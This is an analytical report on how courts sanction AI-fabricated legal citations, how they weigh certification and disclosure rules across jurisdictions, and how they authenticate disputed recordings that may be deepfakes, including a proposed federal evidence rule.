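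Earlier financial penalties did not deter one Pennsylvania lawyer. In *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, Scott (2026) fined Raja Rajan $5,000 for misusing AI and ordered him to take "additional" training on AI and legal ethics and provide proof of the courses he had already taken. The wording suggests that this was not the first such order. Rajan had asked for a $950 penalty, partly because he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). It is unclear how much of that sum was related to AI.

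Repeat cases against the same lawyer can also mislead about whether penalties deter. In another order, the District of Connecticut found AI-generated false quotations in a second brief by the lawyer fined $500 in *Cojom*. If he filed that brief before the fine, it isn't evidence of whether the fine worked. Similarly, the lawyer in Pfefferkorn's study whom courts called out in four cases within 30 days may have filed all four briefs before the first judge noticed.

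Only five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. The others may have started checking their citations after being caught, but they may also have had little time to reoffend before the study ended, or have reoffended unnoticed. Comparing lawyers who received large fines with those who received small ones would not show whether penalties deter, because judges give the largest fines to the worst offenders, who are probably also the most likely to reoffend.

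A better test would be to randomly sample briefs from before and after a prominent local ruling, check every citation, and compare the change in the share that are fabricated with the change in nearby courts. *Whiting* would suit this test, since lawyers in the Sixth Circuit had more reason to notice it than lawyers elsewhere. Checking the citations would be laborious, but software could do the first pass.

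### Deterring the easy errors

Penalties may also change which errors reach the courts. The $750 in the example covers looking up 30 cases but not reading them. If reading each one properly takes half an hour, checking costs $4,500, and a $5,000 fine justifies that only if the chance of being caught exceeds 90%. The chance is probably lower for an error that only reading would reveal than for a nonexistent case, because the opponent has to read the decision too. A lawyer who only weighs the fine against the cost of checking would therefore confirm that the cases exist but not read them.

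Elrod writes that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, a sign that fabrication may be shifting away from invented cases. Penalties may not be the cause, because better models, which invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, could produce the same pattern.

In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, pointed out fictitious citations and fabricated quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

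### Law firms and insurers

A law firm can require checks more easily than a court can punish lawyers for skipping them, because the firm sees the brief before it is filed. Whether a firm does so depends partly on whether it has to pay for fabricated citations. Judge Castel made the firm in *Mata* jointly liable for the penalty. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports that, in what appears to be the *Leiske* case, a judge fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalise his firm.

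A written policy is not enough to prevent fabricated citations. In *Withers*, Williams ignored her firm's policy. Hersh, the managing attorney of her firm, swore to the Texas court in June 2025 that the firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candour. A firm that wants a stronger safeguard than a promise could have a second person open every cited case before filing.

Malpractice insurers also have a reason to deter fake citations, since a client who loses because of one may sue the lawyer. *Sixth Circuit Signals Zero Tolerance for AI Hallucinations in Appellate Practice*, a notice from the Kentucky malpractice insurer LMICK, urges lawyers to read *Farris* closely. Insurers could also charge more to firms that don't check citations, which would give those firms a reason to start checking before anyone is caught.

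### People without a lawyer

About 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database in June 2026 involved self-represented litigants. They have no law licence, so they can't be suspended or referred to the bar, and many have little money for fines. Even if penalties deterred every lawyer, most of the known cases would still have occurred.

Courts usually penalize self-represented litigants lightly. Of the 28 in the January 2026 sample, 16 received a warning and only three had to pay anything. A federal court in California ordered one to pay $500, and an Israeli small claims court ordered another to pay 3,000 shekels. One court struck a litigant's filings, and a magistrate judge in Texas recommended dismissing a case permanently.

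The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) told one litigant that fictitious citations are sanctionable no matter who files them, but added that the state's judges traditionally give people without lawyers "some degree of latitude". In a case summarised in the *AI sanction cases archive* (2025), a plaintiff had also broken a local rule by not disclosing his use of AI, but the court only cautioned him, because he had no lawyer and nobody had warned him before.

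In the deterrence model, if a first offence brings only a warning, p × S is close to zero for anyone who has not yet been caught. Most of these people are probably in court for the only time in their lives, so they may never file another brief that a warning could improve. They are also unlikely to read legal news, so fining one of them does little to deter the others.

One argument for leniency is that these litigants may not have known that a chatbot could invent cases, and a warning would inform them just as effectively as a fine. Another is that a heavy fine could push them to give up AI, or to drop a lawsuit that may have merit despite a bad brief. Liu and colleagues cite a bankruptcy court's view that people without lawyers have the most to gain from AI's ability to improve access to justice.

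However, the opponent spends just as long searching for a fake case no matter who filed it, and may be no richer than the filer. One answer is to make the filer reimburse only the cost of that work. In 2025, for example, a federal court in Mississippi ordered a self-represented man who had sued Amazon to pay what the company had spent responding to his fabricated citations. Even that amount can be large for an individual when the other side's lawyers charge commercial rates.

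Judges can also wait for a second offence, when a litigant who has already been warned can no longer plead ignorance. The court can then strike the filing or dismiss the case, which works even if the litigant has no money. Two of the 28 January entries involving self-represented litigants each appear to be the second entry for a case. The court struck the filings in one and issued a warning in the other.

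## What do certification and disclosure rules add?

A court rule can reach people before they file, while they can still check their work, whereas a judge's warning comes only after the bad brief is on file. Some American courts require filers to disclose that they used AI. Others require them to certify that a person checked the citations, and a few ban or limit AI in court papers.

### What each kind of rule changes

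With a disclosure rule, the judge and the opponent know which briefs to check. According to Yeary (2026), filers in the federal trial courts of northern Texas must disclose the use of generative AI on the first page of a brief, under a separate heading, and the judge can order them to identify the AI-written parts.

A careless filer can add the heading and still check nothing. An ignorant filer, such as someone who copies an AI answer from an internet search, may not know there is anything to disclose. A dishonest filer can leave the heading out. Disclosure also becomes less informative as more lawyers use AI. If 90 briefs in 100 carry the heading, a judge who checks only those saves a tenth of the work of checking all 100.

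A certification rule makes the filer vouch for having done a specific task. It reminds a careless filer to check, and it may teach an ignorant one that chatbots invent cases. A dishonest filer will sign anyway, but the court then has a false statement to punish. The *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, from one judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign the certificate. In *Mata*, only LoDuca signed the filing, although Schwartz had done the research.

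A ban on using AI protects careless and ignorant filers from invented cases if they obey it, but it takes away a tool that people without lawyers may badly need. A dishonest filer can ignore it with little risk, because AI use is hard to prove. Yeary lists the federal court for western North Carolina among those that prohibit AI in filings, but that court's 2024 order exempts AI built into standard research services such as Westlaw and Lexis. The faulty brief in *Farris* came from Westlaw's CoCounsel, so a ban with this exception might not have prevented it.

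### From one judge's order to a patchwork

Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in Dallas issued the first widely noticed certification order on 30 May 2023, about three weeks before the *Mata* sanctions. Everyone appearing before him had to certify either that generative AI would not draft their filings or that a person would check its output against printed reporters or a traditional legal database. Other judges soon wrote their own versions.

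In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed a similar certificate for every filing. Lawyers would have stated either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy. An article in The Texas Lawbook called the proposal "largely redundant of existing rules" and warned that it could lead to side disputes over the certificates. The court dropped the idea in 2024 after lawyers objected.

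Individual courts kept writing rules. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* describes how one federal court decided to extend its checking requirement from self-represented litigants to all filers in December 2025. Some rules quickly became outdated. The Bankruptcy Appellate Panel of the Tenth Circuit's *In re* (2025), a general order on AI from that September, gives Google Bard as an example of the technology, although Google had renamed it Gemini in early 2024.

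The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and five other western and plains states, announced a rule on 20 November 2026. From January 2027, lawyers and self-represented parties must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. Henderson reports that if a filer violates the rule, judges may strike the document, treat the affected issue as waived, or dismiss the appeal. They may also impose a fine or make the filer pay some of the opponent's fees. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting, no other federal appeals court has a specific AI requirement. The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings, but that the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings that lawyers had not checked.

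State courts disagree about disclosure. New York's courts issued a guide in October 2026 that doesn't require lawyers to disclose AI use but does require them to verify every citation and document the checks (The Professions Cloud, *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys*, 2026). In the same month, a county court near Atlanta began requiring disclosure. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026) links that order to the Hannah Payne case, in which a prosecutor's fake citations ended up in a ruling. Connecticut's state judges require filers to verify AI-generated evidence as well as citations, and threaten to end the cases of those who don't (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). In Pennsylvania, a committee advising the state's highest court was still considering a verification rule in November (Couloumbis,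 *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*, 2026).

### Florida's rule and the Texas proposal

Several of Florida's judicial circuits had issued separate disclosure and certification orders. On 28 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida replaced them with a single sentence in the state's rule on signatures. Under *In re* (2026), case number SC2026-0673, anyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A companion order bars Florida courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, though they may still teach people about AI and warn them about sanctions.

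The rule has been in force since 15 June. The court adopted it without first asking for comments, but accepted them afterwards until 11 August.

The new sentence about legal authorities is stricter than the one next to it, in which signers vouch that a document has good grounds only "to the best of" their knowledge, information and belief. The new sentence has no such qualification, so a lawyer who honestly trusted a research tool has still made a false representation if a cited case does not exist. The judge can consider that the mistake was honest when choosing a sanction, or impose none.

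Texas wrote its proposal after the state's Supreme Court Advisory Committee (2026) publicly debated a draft in January 2026. The draft mentioned citations generated by AI and required citations to "substantiate the asserted contentions". Richard Orsinger, a member, asked how anyone would prove that a citation came from AI and not, say, from a typo in teaching materials. He preferred to penalize fictitious citations whatever their source. Other members worried that lawyers would seek sanctions over ordinary disagreements about what a real case means.

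The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), dated 26 June, avoids both problems. The proposed rule does not mention AI, but an official comment names it as the main reason for the change and says the rule does not govern disputes over how to interpret existing authorities.

| | Florida | Texas proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer represents | The authorities exist and are accurately cited | The signer verified the filing's accuracy, including that citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated" |
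| Who is covered | Lawyers and self-represented parties | Lawyers and self-represented parties |
| Sanctions | From a reprimand to contempt or dismissal | A similar range, but proportionate; before contempt, striking or dismissal, the judge must try a lesser sanction or explain why it would not be enough |
| Status | In force since 15 June 2026 | Proposed, with a planned start on 1 October 2026 |

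It is unclear whether the Texas rule has taken effect. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Rules Advisories*, a list of its orders, showed no final approval in early September, and Demir still called the rule a proposal in October.

The Texas wording covers misdescribed cases more clearly than Florida's "accurately cited," which could mean that the volume and page are right or that the case supports the point. This ambiguity matters because misdescribed real cases are common in court.

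### England, Canada and New South Wales

The leading English decision, *Ayinde v. Haringey* (June 2025), dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases against a London council. In the other, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The High Court referred the lawyers to their regulators and listed its powers, which range from public criticism to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

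The judges said that guidance to lawyers was not enough on its own, and that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms had to take practical steps to ensure people followed it. They did not introduce a certificate, but said the court would ask in future cases whether those leaders had taken such steps. This puts pressure on the people who can check a filing before it reaches the court.

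The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, consulted on AI in early 2026. It proposed no general duty to disclose AI use in documents for which a named lawyer takes professional responsibility. For witness statements prepared for trial, it proposed a declaration that AI had not generated the content.

Canada's Federal Court issued a notice in December 2023, updated in May 2024, that requires disclosure. If a document contains AI-generated content, the filer must declare this in its first paragraph. The court states in the notice that it will not draw an adverse inference from the declaration alone. Without that assurance, even a filer who had checked everything would have a reason not to disclose the use of AI.

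The Supreme Court of New South Wales has different rules for evidence and written submissions. Its practice note on generative AI, in force since February 2025, prohibits using AI to generate the content of affidavits or witness statements. Lawyers may use AI for written submissions if they state in the document that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant. They may not rely solely on another AI tool to check this. The distinction makes sense because checking a precedent is much easier than checking whether a witness's words are the witness's own.

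### Does a certificate only repeat an existing duty?

Certification rules add little in American federal trial courts, because Rule 11 already makes every signature on a filing a certificate that the filer has made a reasonable inquiry. Rule 11 also covers people without lawyers. The Tenth Circuit, an appeals court, could punish AI misuse before it had a rule about AI. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the court upheld the dismissal of a self-represented woman's discrimination claims and, in the alternative, dismissed her appeal as a sanction for misusing AI.

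The objection is weaker in Texas. The state's existing Rule 13 allows sanctions for a groundless filing only if the signer also acted in bad faith or meant to harass someone. That rule is hard to apply to a lawyer who honestly trusted a chatbot. The rules for Texas appeals had no general equivalent, which surprised Rich Phillips, a member of the advisory committee, who had always assumed that by signing a brief he vouched for its contents.

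Supporters say that a certificate informs people who don't know the risk, such as many of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's study. But filers who haven't read the rule learn nothing from a certificate they don't see. In Florida, the signature alone makes the representation, and the text of the rule does not mention AI. Under *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence* of the Santa Clara County Superior Court in California, filing a document certifies its accuracy. A certificate that the filer has to write out, like Colorado's, is a better warning, though lawyers may end up pasting it in without thinking.

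The stronger argument is that a certificate makes a breach easier to prove, provided the certificate is about the citations. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit had to question Heather Hersh twice before she admitted using AI. To find a breach of Florida's rule, a judge may only have to establish that the cited case does not exist, without deciding whether the filer used AI, acted in bad faith or made a reasonable inquiry.

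Even when violations are easier to prove, courts may not punish them. Tracy Christopher, who chaired the Texas committee's discussion, said that her appeals court gets many briefs with plainly false citations from people representing themselves. If the request would fail anyway, the judges may not want to spend time on sanctions. She thought striking the brief and ordering a new one would be quicker than holding a hearing. Emily Miskel, another judge, replied that her court had seen this as rewarding the offender with a second try. The Tenth Circuit's option of treating the issue as waived avoids giving the offender that second try.

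Certification rules apply to people without lawyers, but Rule 11 and its state equivalents often cover them already. A new rule can add a warning before the first offence. It can also put these litigants in a difficult position if "accurately cited" includes correctly stating what the case decided, which is hard to judge without legal training. The Texas requirement to consider lesser sanctions first would give them some protection.

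### Do filers comply?

Nobody seems to have published how many filers obey these rules. The evidence consists of individual cases, mostly ones in which the filer was caught.

Some filers ignore disclosure rules, including the self-represented plaintiff whom an American court only cautioned. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), an immigration case in Canada's Federal Court, a lawyer cited nonexistent cases without declaring that he had used AI. He admitted relying on a legal AI tool only after the court had repeatedly asked for copies of the cases. The court later ordered him to pay $100 in costs, an amount too small to give other lawyers much reason to declare AI use.

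False assurances are also easy to find. In *Mata*, LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury without opening the cases. A certificate about AI might not have made him open them either, though he would at least have learned from it what to look for. New York's requirement to document the check may work better, because a lawyer who skipped the check would have to invent a record of it rather than just sign a statement.

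These cases are weak evidence of how common violations are. If a lawyer uses AI without disclosing it but checks the citations properly, probably nobody will find out. Breaches of a disclosure rule are therefore discovered mainly when something else is wrong with the brief. A false certificate is easier to detect, since anyone can test it by looking up the citations.

Researchers could use Florida to test whether the form of the rule matters. Before 15 June 2026, some of its circuits required AI disclosures and certificates and others did not. On that day, all of them switched to the same signature rule. Researchers could compare sampled briefs from both groups before and after the switch, much as they could for *Whiting*. If fabricated citations became more common in the circuits that had required written certificates, relative to the others, that would suggest that requiring a written certificate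 helps prevent them.

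## How does a court decide whether a recording is genuine, and would a deepfake rule help?

Anyone can expose a false certificate about citations by looking up the cases, but recordings have no comparable index to check. When a party says a recording is a deepfake, an American court applies its authentication rules, which are decades older than the technology and leave most of the decision to the jury.

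### The low threshold in Rule 901

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item need only produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. If so, the item passes this test, and the jury decides whether it is genuine.

Rule 901(b) gives examples of evidence that is enough to authenticate an item. A witness with knowledge can testify that the item is what the proponent claims. An expert can compare it with a sample known to be genuine. The proponent can also point to its appearance, contents and other distinctive characteristics. Rule 902 lists "self-authenticating" items, which need no witness, such as newspapers, sealed and signed public records, and computer records certified by a qualified person.

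Suppose Dana sues her former business partner, Paul, for taking $40,000 from their company. She offers a voicemail in which a man says he took the money and will pay it back. Paul denies leaving the message. Dana testifies that she worked with Paul for ten years and recognises his voice. The judge may think there is a 30% chance that the voicemail is genuine, but a reasonable juror could believe Dana, so the voicemail satisfies Rule 901(a) and the jury hears it.

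Dana could honestly identify the voice as Paul's even if someone else had cloned it and called her number. A certificate under Rule 902 would not help Paul either, because a technician could truthfully certify that the phone company's system stored the message on a certain afternoon, whoever or whatever was speaking.

An example with invented numbers shows how much cloning can weaken Dana's testimony. Suppose that the message has a 50% chance of being genuine before she testifies, and that she would recognise Paul in 95% of genuine messages. If only 10% of fakes would fool her, as might be true of human impersonators, her testimony raises the chance that the message is genuine to 90% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10)). If 90% of fakes would fool her, it raises the chance only to 51% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)). Her testimony satisfies Rule 901(a) in both cases.

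A federal court in Virginia faced a similar dispute in *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026). The plaintiff wanted to enforce a settlement and offered a recording of a phone call, which the defendant said was a deepfake. After a hearing, the court accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice had identified it. The case is one of several recent ones in the May meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules. Daniel Capra, a Fordham law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, objects that the voice-identification test is too easy to pass, since a deepfake can fool people who know the speaker well.

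### The draft rule, step by step

The committee has been studying deepfakes since 2023. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out its working draft of a new Rule 901(c), which has two main steps:

1. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, must present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication.
2. If the party does so, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is "more likely than not authentic".

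The first step applies the same low standard as Rule 901(a), but to the opponent. A reasonable juror could sometimes believe either side, so both sides can meet the standard for the same item. When they do, the judge decides in the second step which side is probably right.

Paul cannot get past the first step just by saying that voices are easy to clone. He needs evidence about this voicemail, such as phone company records showing no call to Dana that day. Capra suggested that the device a file came from, or its place among other files, could be enough. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose article is in the committee's papers, gives the example of a screenshot of a threatening message with no matching entry in the phone's message database.

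Paul may have no such evidence. The committee was unsure whether a sworn denial would be enough, according to the minutes in the report by its chair, federal judge Jesse Furman. Furman thought the first step might be fairly easy to satisfy, for example with a defendant's affidavit that he was not the person in a video. Capra answered that the judge would still have to find such evidence sufficient, and that simply claiming a video was a deepfake would not be enough.

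If an affidavit is enough to meet the first step, anyone willing to risk perjury can force the proponent to prove that a genuine recording is genuine. But requiring more fails the people who most need the rule, those who know they never said the words and have no other way to show it. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked how an opponent could ever make the required showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty.

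The draft also covers only generative AI. Phone records might show that Paul made no call, but they wouldn't show whether the voice came from software or a human impersonator. Texas avoided the same problem with fake citations by not mentioning AI in its proposed rule. Furman wondered whether the evidence rule should likewise cover every kind of fake, which would make a definition of generative AI unnecessary. Capra was reluctant because that would change settled law on other evidence, such as social media posts. He also considers older kinds of forgery easier to detect.

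If Paul does produce the phone records, Dana's recognition of his voice will ordinarily not be enough. She could have an expert examine her phone, or produce a later text in which Paul mentions the message. If the judge still thinks the chance that the voicemail is genuine is 50% or less, the jury won't hear it, because Dana has the burden of proof. If the judge puts the chance at 60%, the jury will hear it, but Paul can still argue that it is fake, just as a criminal defendant can tell the jury that police coerced a confession the judge has admitted.

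The draft therefore determines who must pay to test a disputed recording and who loses if the test is inconclusive. It protects Paul from a convincing fake, but if the voicemail is real and Dana has since lost the phone, she may lose her best evidence.

The draft also applies to self-authenticating items, so a certificate under Rule 902 would not exempt a recording from it. Unless the judge orders otherwise, the opponent must give reasonable notice before trial so that the proponent has time to find an expert.

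### Rebecca Delfino's alternative

Delfino, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, proposed in 2023 that judges, not juries, should decide whether audiovisual evidence is authentic. Her rule would have covered every security video and phone recording, disputed or not. *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0* (Delfino, 2025) narrows the proposal to cases where the opposing party presents evidence that generative AI manipulated or fabricated the item. The committee took its focus on generative AI from her. She argues that the broader term "artificial intelligence" could cover harmless tools, such as a filter that sharpens a security video.

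Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman had earlier proposed a rule that weighs the value of the evidence against the harm it might do. The table compares their version with Delfino's, the committee's draft and current law.

| | What the opponent must show first | What the proponent must show |
|---|---|---|
| Current Rule 901(a) | Nothing | Enough for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine |
| Grimm and Grossman | A jury could reasonably find that AI altered or fabricated the item | Its value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect |
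| Delfino | Evidence sufficient to support a finding that generative AI manipulated or fabricated the item | Authentication by a Rule 901(b) method, plus additional proof of reliability |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Evidence sufficient to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the item | The item is more likely than not authentic |

The Grimm and Grossman test is hard to apply to the voicemail. A confession is very valuable evidence if Paul made it and worthless if he didn't, so a judge can't weigh its value without first forming a view on whether it is genuine. Capra revised their proposal so that the judge addresses that question directly, and the committee's draft follows his revision.

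Delfino would require more from both sides. Under her proposal, the challenger must provide expert testimony, forensic evidence or an AI-detection analysis. Paul's phone records might count as forensic evidence, but his affidavit would not. Dana would have to authenticate the voicemail in a traditional way and then add further proof that it is reliable.

Delfino wants the additional proof because a perfect forgery can satisfy Rule 901(b). A witness can say that a video looks like what happened, and a forger can falsify the metadata, the descriptive data attached to a file. That is a good argument against the current threshold, but "reliability" is a confusing word for what the threshold lacks. Courts use the word to describe whether a method gives correct results, and Dana's voicemail involves no method unless it is a fake. The only dispute is whether Paul spoke. The committee's wording addresses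 that question and sets how sure the judge must be.

### Would judges do better than juries?

The draft would mainly give judges a decision that juries now make. Furman told the committee that AI fakes differ from older forgeries because they are very easy to make, they are very hard to detect, and juries find it hard to disregard a recording of someone doing something. Capra argues that judges will also improve with practice, since they see many disputes and a juror usually sees one.

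That argument holds only if judges find out whether they were right. If a judge admits a good fake and nobody exposes it, the judge learns nothing from the case or learns the wrong lesson. Shapiro doubted that a judge would be a better gatekeeper when the fakes are so hard to detect. The higher standard could still help a judge with no special skill, because it lets the judge exclude a recording that nobody can show to be genuine.

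Edward Cheng, a law professor whose essay is in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, thinks courts do not need a new rule. People trust recordings because good fakes used to be rare. If fakes become common, he argues, jurors will trust recordings less and pay more attention to the witness who presents them. He points out that jurors also overrate eyewitnesses and their own ability to spot liars, and that courts generally deal with these errors through cross-examination and expert evidence rather than a special rule.

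Capra replies that jurors could be fooled for years before they adjust. His other objection, which seems stronger, is that if jurors come to distrust all recordings equally, a genuine recording loses as much credibility as a fake. The court still needs some way to tell them apart, and cross-examination may not provide one, because Dana could honestly give the same answers whether the recording is genuine or fake.

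Shapiro's objections were more practical. She said the draft might encourage parties to claim that evidence is fake, delaying trials and forcing the government to hire experts routinely. She also expected judges to excuse criminal defendants from the notice requirement, because courts are reluctant to make them reveal their strategy. The committee's federal public defender wanted to publish the draft for comment.

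The case for the draft rule is weaker where there is no jury. A judge deciding the facts without a jury will give little weight to a recording that is probably fake, whether or not a rule requires the judge to exclude it. Judges decide many family cases this way, and several judges expect deepfakes to appear first in family cases.

### When nobody has shown that a video is fake

A February 2026 case in New York's highest court shows what can happen when a court demands more proof that a recording is genuine without first requiring evidence that it was faked. FBI agents searched the computer of a man suspected of trading child abuse material, who told them he had hacked into home security cameras. They found three clips from 2019 that appeared to show another man sexually abusing his partner's 14-year-old daughter. A family court admitted the clips and found that the girl's mother had failed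 to protect her children.

The higher court ruled 4–3 that the family court should not have admitted the clips. Chief Judge Wilson (2026), in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, noted that the hacker had never testified, that he had cut the clips from longer footage, and that more than two years had passed before the FBI found them. An FBI agent had testified that he saw no sign of tampering, but nobody had asked whether he had looked for it or knew how to. An investigator had matched the living room in the clips to the family's home, but Wilson considered such matching "more suspect" now that forgers can build a deepfake from footage of a real place. The county had no other evidence of abuse, so the court dismissed the case.

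The dissenting judges objected that nobody had mentioned deepfakes at the original hearing, although the lawyers had suggested that someone might have altered the clips. Police had searched the boyfriend's locked bedroom, which had no camera, and found objects that appear in the clips. Judge Madeline Singas argued that the technology of 2022 could not have produced such convincing video, and she cited the committee's draft as a better approach. Under the draft, the mother would first have had to present evidence of fabrication. She had none, so the usual low threshold would have applied, and the clips would probably have met it.

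Capra treats the case as proof that courts would benefit from a rule on deepfakes. But the majority relied mainly on a 1999 decision about a grocery store's security tape, in which the same court had held that a similar match with the store's layout was not enough to authenticate the tape. Wilson wrote that the likelihood of alteration was "beside the point" because the county had not met its burden. New York's standard was therefore already strict before deepfakes, and the majority might have excluded the clips without mentioning deepfakes at all.

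### The liar's dividend

If people doubt genuine recordings because deepfakes exist, anyone with something to hide can benefit by claiming that a real recording is fake. Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. Such a claim costs almost nothing to make but can be expensive to disprove.

In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing over a scuffle with casino security in Nevada said that someone had inserted fake speech into the footage. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the video. The police produced a systems administrator's sworn statement, and the casino produced a forensic analyst's report. The judge also watched the footage and found no evidence of alteration. The claim failed, but several people had to spend time dealing with it.

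The draft's first step would save some of this work, because the proponent would not have to respond to a bare accusation. But the Nevada plaintiff had pointed to something specific, a jolt in the video, and a judge would still have had to decide whether that was enough to support a finding of fabrication.

A party can also leave admissibility uncontested and try to make the jury doubt all the evidence. The committee's proposed note on the draft relies on existing law to prevent this. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court approved a judge's refusal to let a defendant show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message. The defendant had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case, and the judge had excluded it under Rule 403, which covers evidence likely to confuse or mislead a jury. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned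 a judgment for the defence because its lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

Other courts have been more willing to let defendants argue to the jury that a recording is fake. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa man accused of sexual abuse argued throughout his trial that a video of the crime might be a deepfake. The appeals court found no evidence for this and held that the trial court was right to admit the video. But it treated the possibility of a deepfake as something for the jury to weigh, which leaves room for the same speculation in other trials. When a defendant in California claimed that wiretap recordings were fabricated, a federal judge likewise told him that he could put his arguments to the jury.

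Strictly limiting such arguments can also hurt an honest defendant. If Paul did not leave the voicemail and has no phone records, the fact that anyone can clone a voice is an important part of his defence. A juror who doesn't know this may assume the voice must be his. Paul's sworn denial might connect the point to his own case, unlike the general demonstration in *Peterson*, but a judge might not agree.

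### A deepfake that the judge recognised

A California judge caught what appears to be one of the first deepfakes offered as real evidence. Courts had earlier seen several claims that genuine evidence was fake. In the California case, Ariel and Maridol Mendones were suing the property company Cushman & Wakefield and others in a housing dispute. They had no lawyer and sought judgment without a trial, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. They supported their request with videos, photographs and screenshots of messages, presented as statements by witnesses.

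Judge Victoria Kolakowski became suspicious of two videos of a witness, Geri Haas. The papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules quote her order at length. The judge could compare the videos with a third one of Haas that seemed genuine. In the suspect videos, the speaker's voice was monotone, she did not pause where a person would, and her mouth did not match the words. Her accent and gestures also differed from those in the third video. In another exhibit, supposedly a picture from a doorbell camera, a man in colour stood in front of a black-and-white background.

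At a hearing in June 2025, Maridol Mendones said that some of the people in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she could not contact them, according to an excerpt from the order published by EDRM. In July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits and submit sworn declarations. The plaintiffs' explanation depended on Apple's AI features, which require at least an iPhone 15 Pro, but the metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the order's explanation of this mismatch.

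On 9 September the judge found that the two videos were deepfakes and dismissed the lawsuit. According to DDG's *When Deepfakes Enter the Courtroom*, the dismissal was with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. The judge wrote that she wanted to show the public that the court had "zero tolerance" for passing off deepfakes as evidence.

Penalties may deter deepfakes more effectively than they deter fabricated citations. A lawyer can file a fake citation by accident, but people usually make deepfakes deliberately and can weigh the risk first. Dismissal is also a much heavier penalty than most of the fines for fake citations. It deters least when a litigant has a hopeless case and may see a fake as the only chance of winning. Criminal punishment gives that litigant something more to lose. The judge had warned the Mendoneses that she might refer them to the district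 attorney.

The size of the penalty also matters little if the judge cannot recognise the fake. Capra called the one in this case "one of the worst deepfakes ever". Kolakowski remained suspicious of the plaintiffs' other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. A rule like the draft would have let her leave that work to the parties. If the defendants had presented evidence that an exhibit was fake, the plaintiffs would have had to show that it was probably genuine before they could use it.

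### Why judges report so few challenges

The committee has not adopted the draft mainly because few courts seem to need it. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked all federal trial judges, including bankruptcy judges, whether a party had ever challenged a video, photograph or recording in one of their cases as a deepfake. The center received 931 responses, a response rate of 45%, according to the survey report in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

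Only 15 judges had encountered a challenge in 2024 and 2025. Ten judges had seen a single challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Some of these may have been disputes about something else, since one of the four cases the researchers could trace was about whether a party could show a zoomed-in clip of a video already in evidence.

Of the judges who had never met a challenge, 82% said they would require some initial showing before looking into one. That supports the draft's first step in principle, but the judges disagreed about what the showing should be. In 42% of the 679 written answers, the judge would accept some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit. In another 35%, the judge asked only for an argument or a good reason for suspicion, which is less than the draft requires. In only 3% did the judge want expert evidence. Many judges would therefore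 find Paul's own sworn statement enough to satisfy the first step.

Of the judges who had never dealt with a challenge, 55% wanted to amend the rules, compared with 5 of the 15 who had. Fifteen judges are too few to show whether those who have dealt with a challenge are more likely to find the existing rules adequate. Even if 55% of all judges favoured an amendment, a random group of 15 would include five or fewer supporters about 8% of the time.

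The survey also counts only challenges, so it misses any deepfake that fooled everyone. A judge could have admitted several of these and still truthfully answered no. Charlotin's database has the same gap, since it doesn't include fabricated citations that nobody looked up.

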